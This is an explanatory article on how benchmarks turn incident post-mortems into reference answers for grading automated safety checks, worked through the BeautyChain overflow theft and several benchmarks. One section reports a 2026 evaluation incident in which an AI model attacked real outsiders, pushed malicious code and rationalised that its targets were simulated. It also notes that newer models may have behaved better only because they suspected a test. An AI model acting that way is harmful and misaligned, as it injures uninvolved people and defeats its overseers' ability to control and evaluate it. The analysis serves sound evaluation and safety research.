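# Building reference answers from expert post-mortems to evaluate automated safety checks

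## How past incidents are used to test automated safety checks

An automated safety check is a program or an AI agent that looks for a hazard in a system or proposes a guard against it. Some checks are very small. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which two language models write such checks and run them before another AI agent acts. For example, before that agent moves a file, a check looks for an existing file at the destination that the move could overwrite. In a larger check, an AI agent may read an entire codebase and report what an attacker could do with it. Below, "checking agent" means an AI agent whose task is to find the cause of a failure, or the guard or fix that would have prevented it.

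Testing a checking agent requires cases with known answers, and past incidents are an obvious source. The failures really happened, so the hazards aren't artificial. Experts have often written a post-mortem, an analysis that gives the causes and usually some remedies. The evaluator turns the experts' conclusion into a reference answer (also called the "ground truth" or "label"), gives the agent the system or the early symptoms, and compares the agent's answer with the reference. The comparison is difficult because there are usually several ways to prevent an incident, but the reference answer often lists only one.

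### Locating a cause, proposing a guard, writing a fix

Evaluators give checking agents three tasks, one of which is to find the cause of a failure. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 incident reports from five cloud platforms, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. A language model reads an incident's title and a summary of its symptoms, then writes a root cause. The researchers remove any sentence from the summary that reveals the answer. For a delay in Gmail deliveries on 27 April 2022, the reference cause, taken from Google's own report, is a configuration change that disrupted Gmail's traffic management.

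In security work, the cause of an incident is usually a flaw in the code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a test of AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. The test uses flaws from audit contests, where reviewers compete to find bugs. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) added 22 real attacks that happened after every tested model was released, so no model could have read about them in training. The agent reads the contract and writes a report, and it gets credit if the report includes the flaw that the attacker used.

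A guard is a condition that a program checks as it runs, aborting the operation if the condition is false. *FLAMES* (Eshghie, Morello and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write guards at the start and end of a function from the source code alone, with no description of any flaw. Engineers also use incidents to test guards they have already installed. *Agent Mesh* (2026), which describes a platform for AI agents, reintroduces the fault that led to a guard and requires the guard to trip. It deleted two guards that no reintroduced fault could trip.

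When an agent edits code to fix a flaw, EVMbench runs the edited code to check that the program's original tests still pass and the prepared attack no longer works. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the flaw. When EVMbench's evaluators told the model GPT-5.2 which mechanism was broken, it scored 90.2% on fixes, and Peng and colleagues left fixes out of their own tests partly for that reason.

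### The BeautyChain theft

One incident will serve as the example throughout, because its code is short and its cause is not in dispute. BeautyChain (BEC) was a token on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. A contract kept the table of who owned how much, and its `batchTransfer` function let a holder pay the same amount to as many as 20 recipients at once. The full source is in Lity's *Overflow Protection*, part of the documentation of a smart-contract compiler. Shortened, and with new comments, the function is:

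```solidity
function batchTransfer(address[] _receivers, uint256 _value) ... {
    uint cnt = _receivers.length;             // number of recipients
    uint256 amount = uint256(cnt) * _value;   // total to pay
    require(cnt > 0 && cnt <= 20);            // 1 to 20 recipients
    require(_value > 0                        // can the sender
            && balances[msg.sender] >= amount);   // afford the total?
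    // take amount from the sender,
    // then add _value to each recipient's balance
}
```

A `require` statement aborts the transaction if its condition is false, and Ethereum then undoes everything the transaction has changed. The function therefore appears safe, because the transaction stops before any payments are made if the sender cannot afford the total.

The weak point is the multiplication. A `uint256` variable holds whole numbers from 0 to 2^256 − 1, and in this contract a larger result wraps round to zero like a car's odometer. The attacker named two recipients and a value of 2^255. The total should have been

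2 × 2^255 = 2^256,

which is one more than the variable can hold, so `amount` became exactly 0. Two recipients is a permitted number. The value is greater than zero, and any balance, even an empty one, is at least 0. Both `require` statements passed, the function took nothing from the sender, and it credited each recipient with 2^255 units, or about 5.8 × 10^76. The entire supply of BEC at its creation was 7 × 10^27 units.

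The security firm PeckShield's monitoring system raised an alarm at 03:28 UTC on 22 April 2018. In its post-mortem, available as Knownsec's *New batchOverflow Bug in Multiple ERC20 Smart Contracts (CVE-2018–10299)* (2018), the firm went through the function line by line and traced the theft to the multiplication. It also found the same flaw in more than a dozen other token contracts. The entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2018-10299*, gives the same cause. *Why you should verify the tokens you own* (Sha, 2018) points out that the programmers used SafeMath, a library of arithmetic functions that abort on overflow, but not on the one line that multiplies.

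Published figures for the loss are about $900 million. They probably don't reflect how much the attacker kept, because the exchange OKEx announced two days later that it was rolling back trades in the token, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Exchanges Pause Services Over Contract Bugs* (2018).

Eight years later BEC became a test case. Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, published InvariantEval, a benchmark of 28 real attacks on Ethereum contracts. Each attack comes with one guard that would have stopped it (they call the guards "invariants"). For BEC the recorded guard is a single line, placed just after the function counts the recipients:

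```solidity
require(_value <= uint256(-1) / cnt);
```

`uint256(-1)` is an old way of writing 2^256 − 1, the largest number the variable can hold. Integer division rounds down, so with two recipients the limit on `_value` is 2^255 − 1. The attacker's value was one unit above that limit, so the condition is false and the transaction aborts before any balance changes. The original attack failed when Bobadilla and colleagues re-ran it against the contract with this line in place.

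### From the incident to the score

For a checking agent that has to propose a guard, the evaluation on BEC goes through these stages:

1. The incident is the transaction of 22 April 2018.
2. The post-mortem is PeckShield's analysis, which explains the cause but contains no corrected code.
3. The reference answer is the one-line guard, which the InvariantEval researchers wrote themselves after studying the public record.
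4. The agent's output is whatever guard, or list of guards, it proposes for the contract.
5. A matching rule decides whether that output counts as the reference answer.
6. The score is the result over all the cases, usually a share of matches.

Readers of a published score give the least attention to the matching rule, which varies a good deal between papers. Tran and colleagues measure how similar the agent's text is to the reference text, both in shared words and in meaning, which they compare using a language model's numerical representation of the words. They concede that a prediction can score high on similarity and still name the wrong cause. Peng and colleagues follow EVMbench in using a language model as a judge, which reads the description of the reference flaw and the agent's report, then accepts or rejects the report. They tested three such judges on 120 reports that described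 the right flaw in slightly altered form, and all three accepted every report. This is good evidence that the judges recognise the reference flaw when the wording changes. The test included no correct answers that differed from the reference in substance, so it doesn't show whether the judges would accept them.

Bobadilla and colleagues used a stricter rule to test whether existing tools could find the 28 guards. The tools' outputs did not show precisely enough how to change a contract, so the researchers could not re-run the attacks and instead checked whether the reference guard appeared in the output. FLAMES proposed at least one guard for the vulnerable function in all 28 contracts, and 2 matched. Two other tools, InvCon and InvCon+, proposed guards for 13 and 24 contracts, and none matched.

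BEC is not one of the two matches, so all three tools count as having missed it. That includes FLAMES, even though Eshghie and colleagues use the BeautyChain theft in their FLAMES paper as an example of an attack that a one-line guard would have blocked. FLAMES did propose a guard for `batchTransfer`, but the match count doesn't show whether that guard is useless or would work despite differing from the reference answer.

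### Precision, recall and consistency

Evaluators mostly summarise the matches in three numbers.

Precision is the share of an agent's outputs that are right. If an agent proposes ten guards and six match the reference answers, its measured precision is 6 in 10. Its true precision may differ, because that is the share of the ten that are valid, whether or not they appear in the reference answers.

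Recall is the share of reference flaws that an agent finds. Peng and colleagues collected real attacks, each with one reference flaw, and tested agents on them. The best agent in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of the 20 flaws for which its answers were successfully graded, a recall of 65%. An agent can raise its recall by reporting everything that looks suspicious. Peng and colleagues point out that neither EVMbench nor their own test penalises false alarms, so an agent with 65% recall may also have reported many of them.

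Consistency, or run-to-run agreement, is how often repeated runs of the same agent on the same case give the same answer. If an evaluator runs an agent twice on each of ten incidents and the two answers agree on seven, the agreement is 7 in 10. Many evaluators cannot report this number. Peng and colleagues ran most of their configurations once, and they warn against reading much into small differences between scores.

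Evaluators measure precision and recall against the reference answer. They can measure consistency without it by comparing two runs directly, but they still need a rule for when two answers count as the same. That rule may simply be whether both answers match the reference.

### A guard that the reference does not list

BEC shows how a correct answer can fail to match. Instead of adding a condition, a programmer could replace the bare multiplication with the version in the SafeMath library, which the contract already contained:

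```solidity
uint256 amount = uint256(cnt).mul(_value);
```

The library's `mul` function multiplies the two numbers, divides the product by the first, and aborts unless the result equals the second. With the attacker's inputs, the product wraps around to 0. Dividing 0 by 2 gives 0, not 2^255, so the transaction aborts at this line and no balance changes.

The author derived this alternative from the contract's source code. InvariantEval does not record it, and the argument for it relies on arithmetic rather than a replay of the attack. The alternative is not unusual, though, since the same function already used SafeMath for its additions and subtractions, and Lity's compiler makes this substitution automatically for every integer operation.

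For any permitted number of recipients, the checked multiplication and the recorded guard reject the same calls. The recorded guard allows a call when `_value` is at most (2^256 − 1) / `cnt`, rounded down. Because `_value` and `cnt` are whole numbers, this is the same as requiring their true product to be at most 2^256 − 1, which is the condition under which `mul` does not abort.

An exact comparison would still mark the checked multiplication wrong, because that fix has no `require` statement or upper limit on `_value`, and it changes an existing line while the reference adds a new one. A test for logical equivalence would accept it, but would reject other candidate fixes for BEC that stop the theft and handle some honest payments differently from the reference.

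The choice of rule also matters for real tools. Eshghie and colleagues scored FLAMES in two ways. When they removed 5,000 conditions written by human programmers and asked the model to restore them, 44.5% of its answers were identical or equivalent to the originals. When they inserted its guards into 108 vulnerable contracts and ran the attacks, it stopped 22 of them (20.4%) without breaking the contract. The two tests used different cases and measured different things. The first measured resemblance to what an expert wrote, as does the 2 in 28 on InvariantEval, and the second measured success in stopping an attack.

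When the reference lists only one of several correct answers, an agent can score low because its guards do not work or because it proposes a correct guard that the reference omits. On BEC, for example, an agent could score low by proposing the checked multiplication every time.

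## What expert post-mortems record and what they leave out

PeckShield's post-mortem of the BEC theft gives the cause but no corrected code. Post-mortems often have gaps like this. Investigators write to explain an event and to get something changed, and one working remedy is usually enough for that, so the gaps are rarely due to carelessness.

### Where an investigation stops

An investigator works backwards from the harm, asking why each step happened. PeckShield traced the BEC theft back only as far as a multiplication that overflowed. The multiplication could overflow because the programmers had not used SafeMath on that line, nobody caught the omission before the contract went live, and the compiler did not check the arithmetic itself. An upper limit on `_value`, a checked multiplication, a better code review, or a compiler like Lity's that adds the check everywhere could each have prevented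 the theft.

Richard Cook, an anaesthesiologist who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that it is a mistake to call any one such point the root cause. In Cook's account, a serious accident in a well-defended system needs several faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so an accident that needed three faults had at least three possible remedies. BEC was far simpler than the hospitals Cook had in mind, but its list still has four items.

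Investigators stop according to what the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called a "stop rule". In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), Rasmussen wrote that people tracing an accident backwards stop when the information runs out, when they reach a familiar kind of fault that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. An operator, a designer and a judge can therefore start from the same facts and settle on different causes because of their different roles. PeckShield stopped at an overflow, which was both familiar and fixable. The bug was so well known that programmers had a library to prevent it, and the fix was one line long.

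Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden for *What you find is not always what you fix*, which is summarised on the patient-safety website pslhub. They found that many investigations end at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which someone can find a practical remedy at the time. Most of the pressures the investigators described came from the organisations around them rather than from flawed thinking, so more careful reasoning would probably not remove them. The study rests on interviews and doesn't measure how often investigations stop early.

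This matters for scoring because "practical" means practical for one organisation, with the budget and powers it had that year. A checking agent given only the code or the symptoms lacks this information, so it may propose a remedy that works just as well but that the organisation could not afford.

Investigators' training also narrows what they find. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, which, roughly, treat an accident as chains of failures and weakened defences that come together. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their model, and that those causes typically become the list of things to fix.

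An industry can keep one accident model for a long time. By 2008, the Swedish nuclear industry had used the same investigation method since the 1990s. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) surveyed the alternatives for the country's nuclear regulator. If an evaluator builds a benchmark from one industry's post-mortems, the reference answers are likely to omit the same kinds of remedy repeatedly, and adding more cases from that industry would not help.

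### Judging a case when the outcome is known

Investigators know how the incident ended, and this changes how they judge what came before it. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. The researchers also wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

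Hindsight can make one precaution in a post-mortem look like the obvious choice. Even if that precaution would have prevented the incident, a checking agent given only what people knew beforehand may have no reason to prefer it to a dozen others.

Experts who all know the outcome also disagree with each other. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001), 14 trained internists produced 383 reviews of the records of 111 patients who had died in seven US veterans' hospitals. They rated 22.7% of deaths among patients in active care as at least possibly preventable, and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. The reliability of these ratings was only 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale where 1 means that ratings differ only because the cases differ.

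Hayward and Hofer then allowed for the patients' prognosis and the spread of the ratings, and estimated that 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health with optimal care. Estimates from the same records therefore ranged from 0.5% to 22.7%, depending on the exact question and how the researchers combined the reviewers' answers. If an evaluator used one reviewer's verdict on each death as the reference answer, the benchmark would in large part measure agreement with that reviewer.

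Expert judgement is probably most reliable on narrow technical questions and least reliable on questions about people and organisations. For BEC, anyone can redo the arithmetic, and two competent engineers would be unlikely to disagree about whether a given guard stops the theft, though they might well disagree about whether the "real" cause was the missing check or the missing review. Hospital deaths are harder to judge because nobody can treat the patient again and see what happens.

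Researchers who compile incident datasets don't always report agreement between coders. For *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges*, Samiha, Rahman and Mukta (2026) classified 48 thefts from bridges, services that move assets between blockchains. One author classified each theft and a second checked the result. Because the two codings were not fully independent, the researchers chose not to report an agreement score, which is more honest than reporting an inflated one. Tran and colleagues report agreement for CloudIR-Bench, but their figures measure how consistently two readers extracted a cause from an engineer's report, not whether the engineer was right.

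### Two investigations of one incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well several models could attack a simulated network. During the tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions against real people and organisations, including a software maintainer unconnected with the test. It did so in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI found no real-world harm. Both organisations investigated, and their reports show how much investigators' mandates affect the cause they record.

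In its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, UK AISI looked first at its own set-up. It explained that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. It conceded that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", as the cybersecurity news site The Record reported. Some of the tasks were also faulty. Their instructions prohibited use of the network that the intended solution required, and Mythos 5 tried to use it in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

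UK AISI named one more omission, according to Cyber Daily. The testers had not told the models to refrain from social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). UK AISI said it had not been clear before the incident that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In hindsight, the instruction looks like an obvious safeguard.

In response to these causes, UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests, then restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

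On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model itself. For the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, deliberately confined themselves to alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. They found two likely causes:

- Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It kept concluding, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, and its clearly invalid arguments always favoured carrying on with the task.
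- Its alignment training may carry over poorly from answering questions to long, difficult tasks. When the researchers asked directly, Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet when they let it resume the task from the same point, it attacked.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training process favoured finishing tasks over reasoning correctly. They call their evidence fairly indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

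The researchers also tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Systems that run long tasks periodically replace the model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before one of the harmful actions, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included a section explicitly forbidding the attack, the model continued it in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition looks like a partial remedy, at least in simulation, but supplying the facts does not. Few post-mortems include a test of this kind.

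Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer models did much better. XenoSpectrum, which compared the two reports, points out that they differ on why. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised they were being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues report that, across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised this possibility far more often. The drop could therefore come from the new training or from the newer models suspecting a test, and nobody yet knows how well the training works as a remedy.

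Access to the training process does not guarantee an answer either. Anthropic had separate incidents of its own in which Claude models got into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment had let those models reach the internet, whereas UK AISI had granted access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its researchers searched the training for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause.

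The accounts of the UK AISI incident are compatible. Järviniemi and colleagues call it essential to harden test environments whatever the model's alignment, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's October analysis as an additional dimension of the same event. But an evaluator who took a reference answer from the August report would record the test set-up as the cause, while one who used the October reports would record the model's reasoning. If a checking agent answered that the institute should not have given the models open internet access, it would match the August reference and miss the October one, even though cutting off the internet would have prevented the actions against outsiders.

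### What investigators do not publish

Outsiders usually cannot settle such questions by checking the evidence themselves. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a small number of researchers at each organisation would analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. Some of the redaction is reasonable, because a maintainer who was attacked has a good claim to privacy.

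Companies often disclose much less. Tran and colleagues left CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud out of CloudIR-Bench because most of those companies' incident reports gave too little detail about causes and mitigations. Many raw reports from the providers they kept contained only a brief statement that the provider had resolved the issue. The researchers discarded these, so the benchmark is weighted towards incidents that companies were willing to explain.

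Incidents that a guard prevented are even rarer in such collections. Samiha and colleagues excluded every attempted attack that someone stopped before it caused a loss. This was sensible because they wanted to measure losses, but it means a collection like theirs contains almost no direct evidence about guards that worked.

### The case for trusting the post-mortem

One could object that the missing alternatives matter less than argued above. Investigators have logs, interviews and transcripts that outsiders never see, and they may have considered the other remedies and rejected them for good reasons. On this view, an agent's answer that differs from the post-mortem is more likely to be wrong than to be a valid remedy the experts overlooked.

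The UK AISI investigation supports part of this reply. Järviniemi and colleagues had the model's full reasoning and used it to check whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake that clearer labels on simulated and real systems would have prevented, as someone who read only the model's own statements might conclude. They catalogued 15 kinds of argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated, and explained why each was invalid. In the most common one, the model noticed that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent too, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers also rejected the explanation that Mythos 5 was not capable enough to reason well, because it gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did.

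Investigators can also have good reasons to pass over a remedy that would have worked. UK AISI had given its models internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Cutting off that access earlier would have prevented the incident but made the test less realistic. An organisation may reasonably reject a remedy for that reason, so the rejection is weak evidence that the remedy would have failed.

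The reply is strongest when investigators write down what they rejected and why, as Järviniemi and colleagues did for the model's arguments. Most post-mortems don't include this. If a remedy is missing from a post-mortem, a reader can't tell whether the author found a flaw in it, preferred something cheaper or never thought of it. An evaluator who scores every unlisted remedy as wrong assumes that the author found a flaw. For BEC that assumption would be false, because the checked multiplication would have stopped the theft.

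Organisations could remove much of this doubt with little effort by asking investigators to briefly list the remedies they considered and explain why they rejected any of them.

### Grading incidents by their sources

For incidents already on record, an evaluator can at least note the source of the stated cause. Samiha and colleagues did this for the bridge thefts they studied. They started with 60 candidate incidents, excluded 12 that fell outside the study's period or scope, and gave each of the remaining 48 an evidence level.

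| Level | Evidence behind the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The project's own post-mortem or fix, backed by one or more technical analyses from outsiders | 21 |
| E2 | Two or more analyses or news reports that are independent of each other | 23 |
| E3 | Nothing beyond the project's own account | 3 |
| E4 | Outsiders' reports and blockchain records, where the project never disclosed a cause | 1 |

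The levels show which cases can support the argument from inside knowledge. By these definitions, the affected project published its own account or fix in the 24 incidents at E1 and E3. In the other 24, outsiders reconstructed the cause and may have known little about which remedies the project had considered. An evaluator could reasonably give more weight to a remedy's absence from an official post-mortem than to its absence from a security firm's. BEC would probably be classed as E2, based on PeckShield's and Sha's analyses, unless the token's developers also published an account.

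An evaluator can also report an agent's score separately for each level. If an agent does much worse on cases with a single source, the evaluator should recheck the references for those cases before blaming the agent. The one E4 case, an attack on the TeleSwap bridge, is an obvious candidate for exclusion because the researchers had to infer its classification from the attacker's behaviour on the blockchain.

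Samiha and colleagues warn that the levels describe where evidence comes from and do not rank its accuracy. Two detailed independent analyses at E2 can contain more information than a short official statement at E3. Independence is also hard to establish, since a second author may have relied on the first. For example, the National Vulnerability Database gives the same cause for the BEC theft as PeckShield, but this adds little if the entry's author relied on PeckShield.

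Good provenance also doesn't guarantee a complete list of remedies, since an E1 incident can have a thoroughly confirmed cause but only one recorded fix. The researchers' method of labelling thefts comes closer to addressing this problem. They gave each theft one primary label, but when a case fell on the boundary between two categories, they flagged it and recorded the alternative label too. They then reclassified the boundary cases to test their main result, and losses were still concentrated in thefts that used forged proofs or stolen credentials.

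## Turning a post-mortem into a reference answer

Researchers usually reduce each incident in a benchmark to one answer, even when the case is borderline. Some lose the alternative labels when they copy text out of a report, and others when they apply a tie-breaking rule. An evaluator who wants to recover those labels has to know at which step they were lost.

### Copying the answer out of a report

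Tran and colleagues built CloudIR-Bench almost entirely from text that engineers had already written. They considered nine cloud services and kept five: Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They left out three because their reports were too thin, and Amazon Web Services because it had published only 17 reports, though these were thorough.

The researchers collected the reports from the companies' public status pages and removed duplicates, keeping only the earliest report for each incident number. This may have removed some alternative remedies, since a later report on the same incident could describe a different one. They then used a keyword filter to discard reports unlikely to contain a cause or a mitigation (the action that ended the incident), and checked the result by hand.

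Two authors with software engineering experience independently marked the passages that gave the summary, the cause and the mitigation. They kept the engineers' wording instead of paraphrasing it, and they deleted summary sentences that revealed the answer. When their labels differed, they discussed the report until they agreed.

This procedure preserves longer-term measures as well as the immediate fix. According to Google's report on the Gmail delay of April 2022, engineers ended the incident by rolling back the configuration change. The report also lists longer-term measures, including releasing future changes in stages instead of worldwide at once. A staged release would probably have confined the delay to some customers. CloudIR-Bench stores such measures in a separate "long-term mitigation" field, which 555 of its 950 incidents have.

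However, the researchers score models on the cause and the mitigation. If a model proposed a staged release for the Gmail incident, the evaluation would compare that answer with the rollback. In this case the engineers recorded an alternative and the annotators kept it, so it is lost only at the scoring stage. An evaluator could easily restore it by accepting a match with either field. The evaluator would first have to decide whether the test should cover only ways to end an incident, such as a rollback, or also ways to prevent or limit the next one, such as a staged release.

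### What agreement between two readers measures

Researchers often support their labels by showing that two people, working separately, chose the same ones. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

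Suppose two engineers read 100 incident reports and record whether the cause was a configuration change or something else.

| | Reader B: configuration | Reader B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: configuration | 41 | 9 |
| Reader A: other | 9 | 41 |

They agree on 82 reports, so p_o is 0.82. Each uses the two labels equally often. By chance, both would choose "configuration" in a quarter of cases and "other" in another quarter, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. If they had agreed on 95 reports, kappa would be about 0.90.

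Those two values are close to the ones in CloudIR-Bench. For the summary, cause and mitigation, Tran and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 to 0.91 for Azure, Google Cloud and Google Workspace, and 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian. They describe the agreement as strong overall, but the lower figures apply to 573 of the 950 incidents, or about 60% of the benchmark. Kappa also needs categories, and the labels are free text, so the figures depend on how the researchers decided that two passages matched.

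Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If configuration changes had caused 90 of the 100 incidents, two readers could agree on 90 reports and still have a kappa of only 0.44, because they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. For this reason, it helps to publish the raw agreement next to kappa.

Even a kappa of 0.9 does not show that the recorded remedy is the only valid one. Both readers of the Gmail incident report would pick the rollback, because it is the only action the report describes as ending the delay. They would do so even if a dozen other remedies would have worked. Tran and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that their annotators had no contact with the system owners and that the labels reflect what engineers chose to document under operational and disclosure constraints.

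Disagreement may be more informative than agreement. When two competent readers pick different causes from one report, the report may be vague, or it may describe two causes that both mattered. The readers then discuss the report and settle on a single label, so nobody can tell which explanation is right unless the researchers publish the two original labels.

### Writing a guard that the post-mortem lacks

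For attacks on smart contracts, such as the BEC theft, there is often no remedy to copy. Bobadilla and colleagues wrote their own remedies for InvariantEval, starting from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of programs that reproduce past attacks. It covered 871 attacks, 359 of them on Ethereum.

For each attack the team took on, two authors independently wrote a guard, with a limit of eight hours per case. They could consult the post-mortems, the contract's source code and the re-enactment. The guard had to stop the attack without blocking legitimate use. A third author settled any disagreement. The team then replayed transactions against each guard and confirmed that all of them stopped the attack, but found that a few would have blocked honest users.

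This procedure adds a condition to the vulnerable function, so it excludes fixes that rewrite an existing line, such as the checked multiplication for BEC.

Other remedies can disappear when the third author steps in. On BEC, for example, one author might have written the published limit on `_value`, and the other might have placed this line after the multiplication:

```solidity
require(amount / cnt == _value);
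```

This is the same test that SafeMath's `mul` performs, so it would also have stopped the theft. Both authors would have been right, but the benchmark would have kept only one guard. Bobadilla and colleagues do not report how often the two authors wrote different guards. This is a pity, because the rate at which two experts independently write different guards that both work would almost directly measure how often an incident has more than one correct answer.

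The time limit also affected the benchmark. The researchers wrote guards for 28 attacks but failed to write them for another 25, which they attribute to the time limit and their limited knowledge of the systems involved. They therefore solved 28 of at least 53 cases, and they do not explain how they chose those cases from the 359.

InvariantEval therefore contains only attacks that its authors could solve in a working day. It probably leans towards attacks with short, recognisable remedies, and an agent that did better than the authors on the other 25 would get no credit for it. A single guard stops every attack in the benchmark, but Bobadilla and colleagues point out that this follows from how they built the reference answers, so it doesn't show how often a simple guard would have been available in general. A better starting point for that estimate is 28 in 53, though even that figure depends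 on how the researchers picked the 53.

### One function and one type per attack

A larger benchmark needs a faster way to write labels. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do most of the labeling. They also started from DeFiHackLabs, using a version with 690 attacks on several blockchains, and kept 541 after removing duplicates and incidents they could not resolve.

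The researchers' "curator" agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads any analyses linked to the incident and traces the attack transaction from one function to the next. It then proposes which function contains the flaw and what type of flaw it is. The researchers reviewed all 541 cases by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies in the function and flaw-type labels.

The reviewers changed about 13% of the 1,082 labels. Each case has two labels, so the corrections affected between 71 and 141 cases, depending on how many needed both changed. That error rate is fairly high for answers that will serve as the standard, so the review was worth doing. But the reviewers were checking the curator's answers rather than labelling the cases from scratch, and people who see a plausible answer first tend to accept it. Having a second team label a sample without seeing the curator's output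 would show how many errors remain.

The researchers define the correct function as the "fix point", the place where a patch would remove the flaw. An attack often passes through several functions. In that case, they use the call graph, a map of which functions call which, to find and label the lowest common ancestor, the nearest function whose calls lead to all the functions involved. For example, if `swap` calls `getPrice` and then `payOut`, and an attack exploits both, the lowest common ancestor is `swap`. A check inside `getPrice` might also have stopped the attack, but an agent that named `getPrice` would score zero.

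Each attack also gets one of five types:

- price manipulation, where the attacker distorts a price that the contract trusts
- accounting error, where the contract's own arithmetic or record-keeping is wrong
- access control, where the wrong people can call a function
- reentrancy, where outside code calls back into the contract before it has finished updating its records
- input validation, where the contract fails to check the values it receives

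When an attack could belong to two types, Huang and colleagues choose the type that matches the smallest code fix. This works only if one fix is clearly the smallest.

The researchers' own worked example, the theft of $8.6 million from the SafeMoon token in March 2023, shows the difficulty. The token's `burn` function destroys tokens, and anyone could call it on someone else's tokens. Either of two short changes would fix this. A programmer could restrict who may call the function, which would make the flaw one of access control, or check that the account named in the call belongs to the caller, which looks more like input validation. The researchers chose input validation, although they describe the flaw as missing "caller validation" and tell the agents to classify problems with who called a function as access control.

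BEC has the same ambiguity. The theft predates the benchmark's cases, which begin in 2020, but the scheme classifies integer overflow as an accounting error. That label fits the checked multiplication, which corrects the arithmetic. But the guard in InvariantEval limits a value supplied by the caller, so an agent that based its answer on this guard could reasonably answer "input validation" and be marked wrong.

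Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the five types can overlap and that choosing between them can require subjective judgement, although they describe the types as mutually exclusive and objective. They had to correct some of the curator's labels because the boundary between price manipulation and accounting errors was unclear, and confusing those two types was also the most common mistake among the models they tested. They attribute this to genuine ambiguity, for example when an attacker uses a large loan to exploit a rounding error in a trading function. Some agents marked wrong may therefore have understood the attack but drawn the boundary elsewhere.

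The scoring leaves little room for this, because an agent must get both labels right to receive any credit. The best configuration, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, named the labelled function in 50.8% of cases and the labelled type in 56.4%, but both in only 37.5%. During development, agents were losing credit for answering "reentrancy" when the label was "unsafe-external-call", so the researchers made a table of equivalent names. The table doesn't help an agent that would fix the flaw in a different place.

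For the separate task of repairing a contract, they avoid labels and run the patched code instead.

### One decisive step in a failed run

The same problem arises when the system that failed is a team of AI agents. A run may consist of dozens of steps in which one agent plans, another searches the web and a third checks the result. If the final answer is wrong, the developers want to know which step caused the error. Usually no post-mortem exists, so annotators read the log and write a short one.

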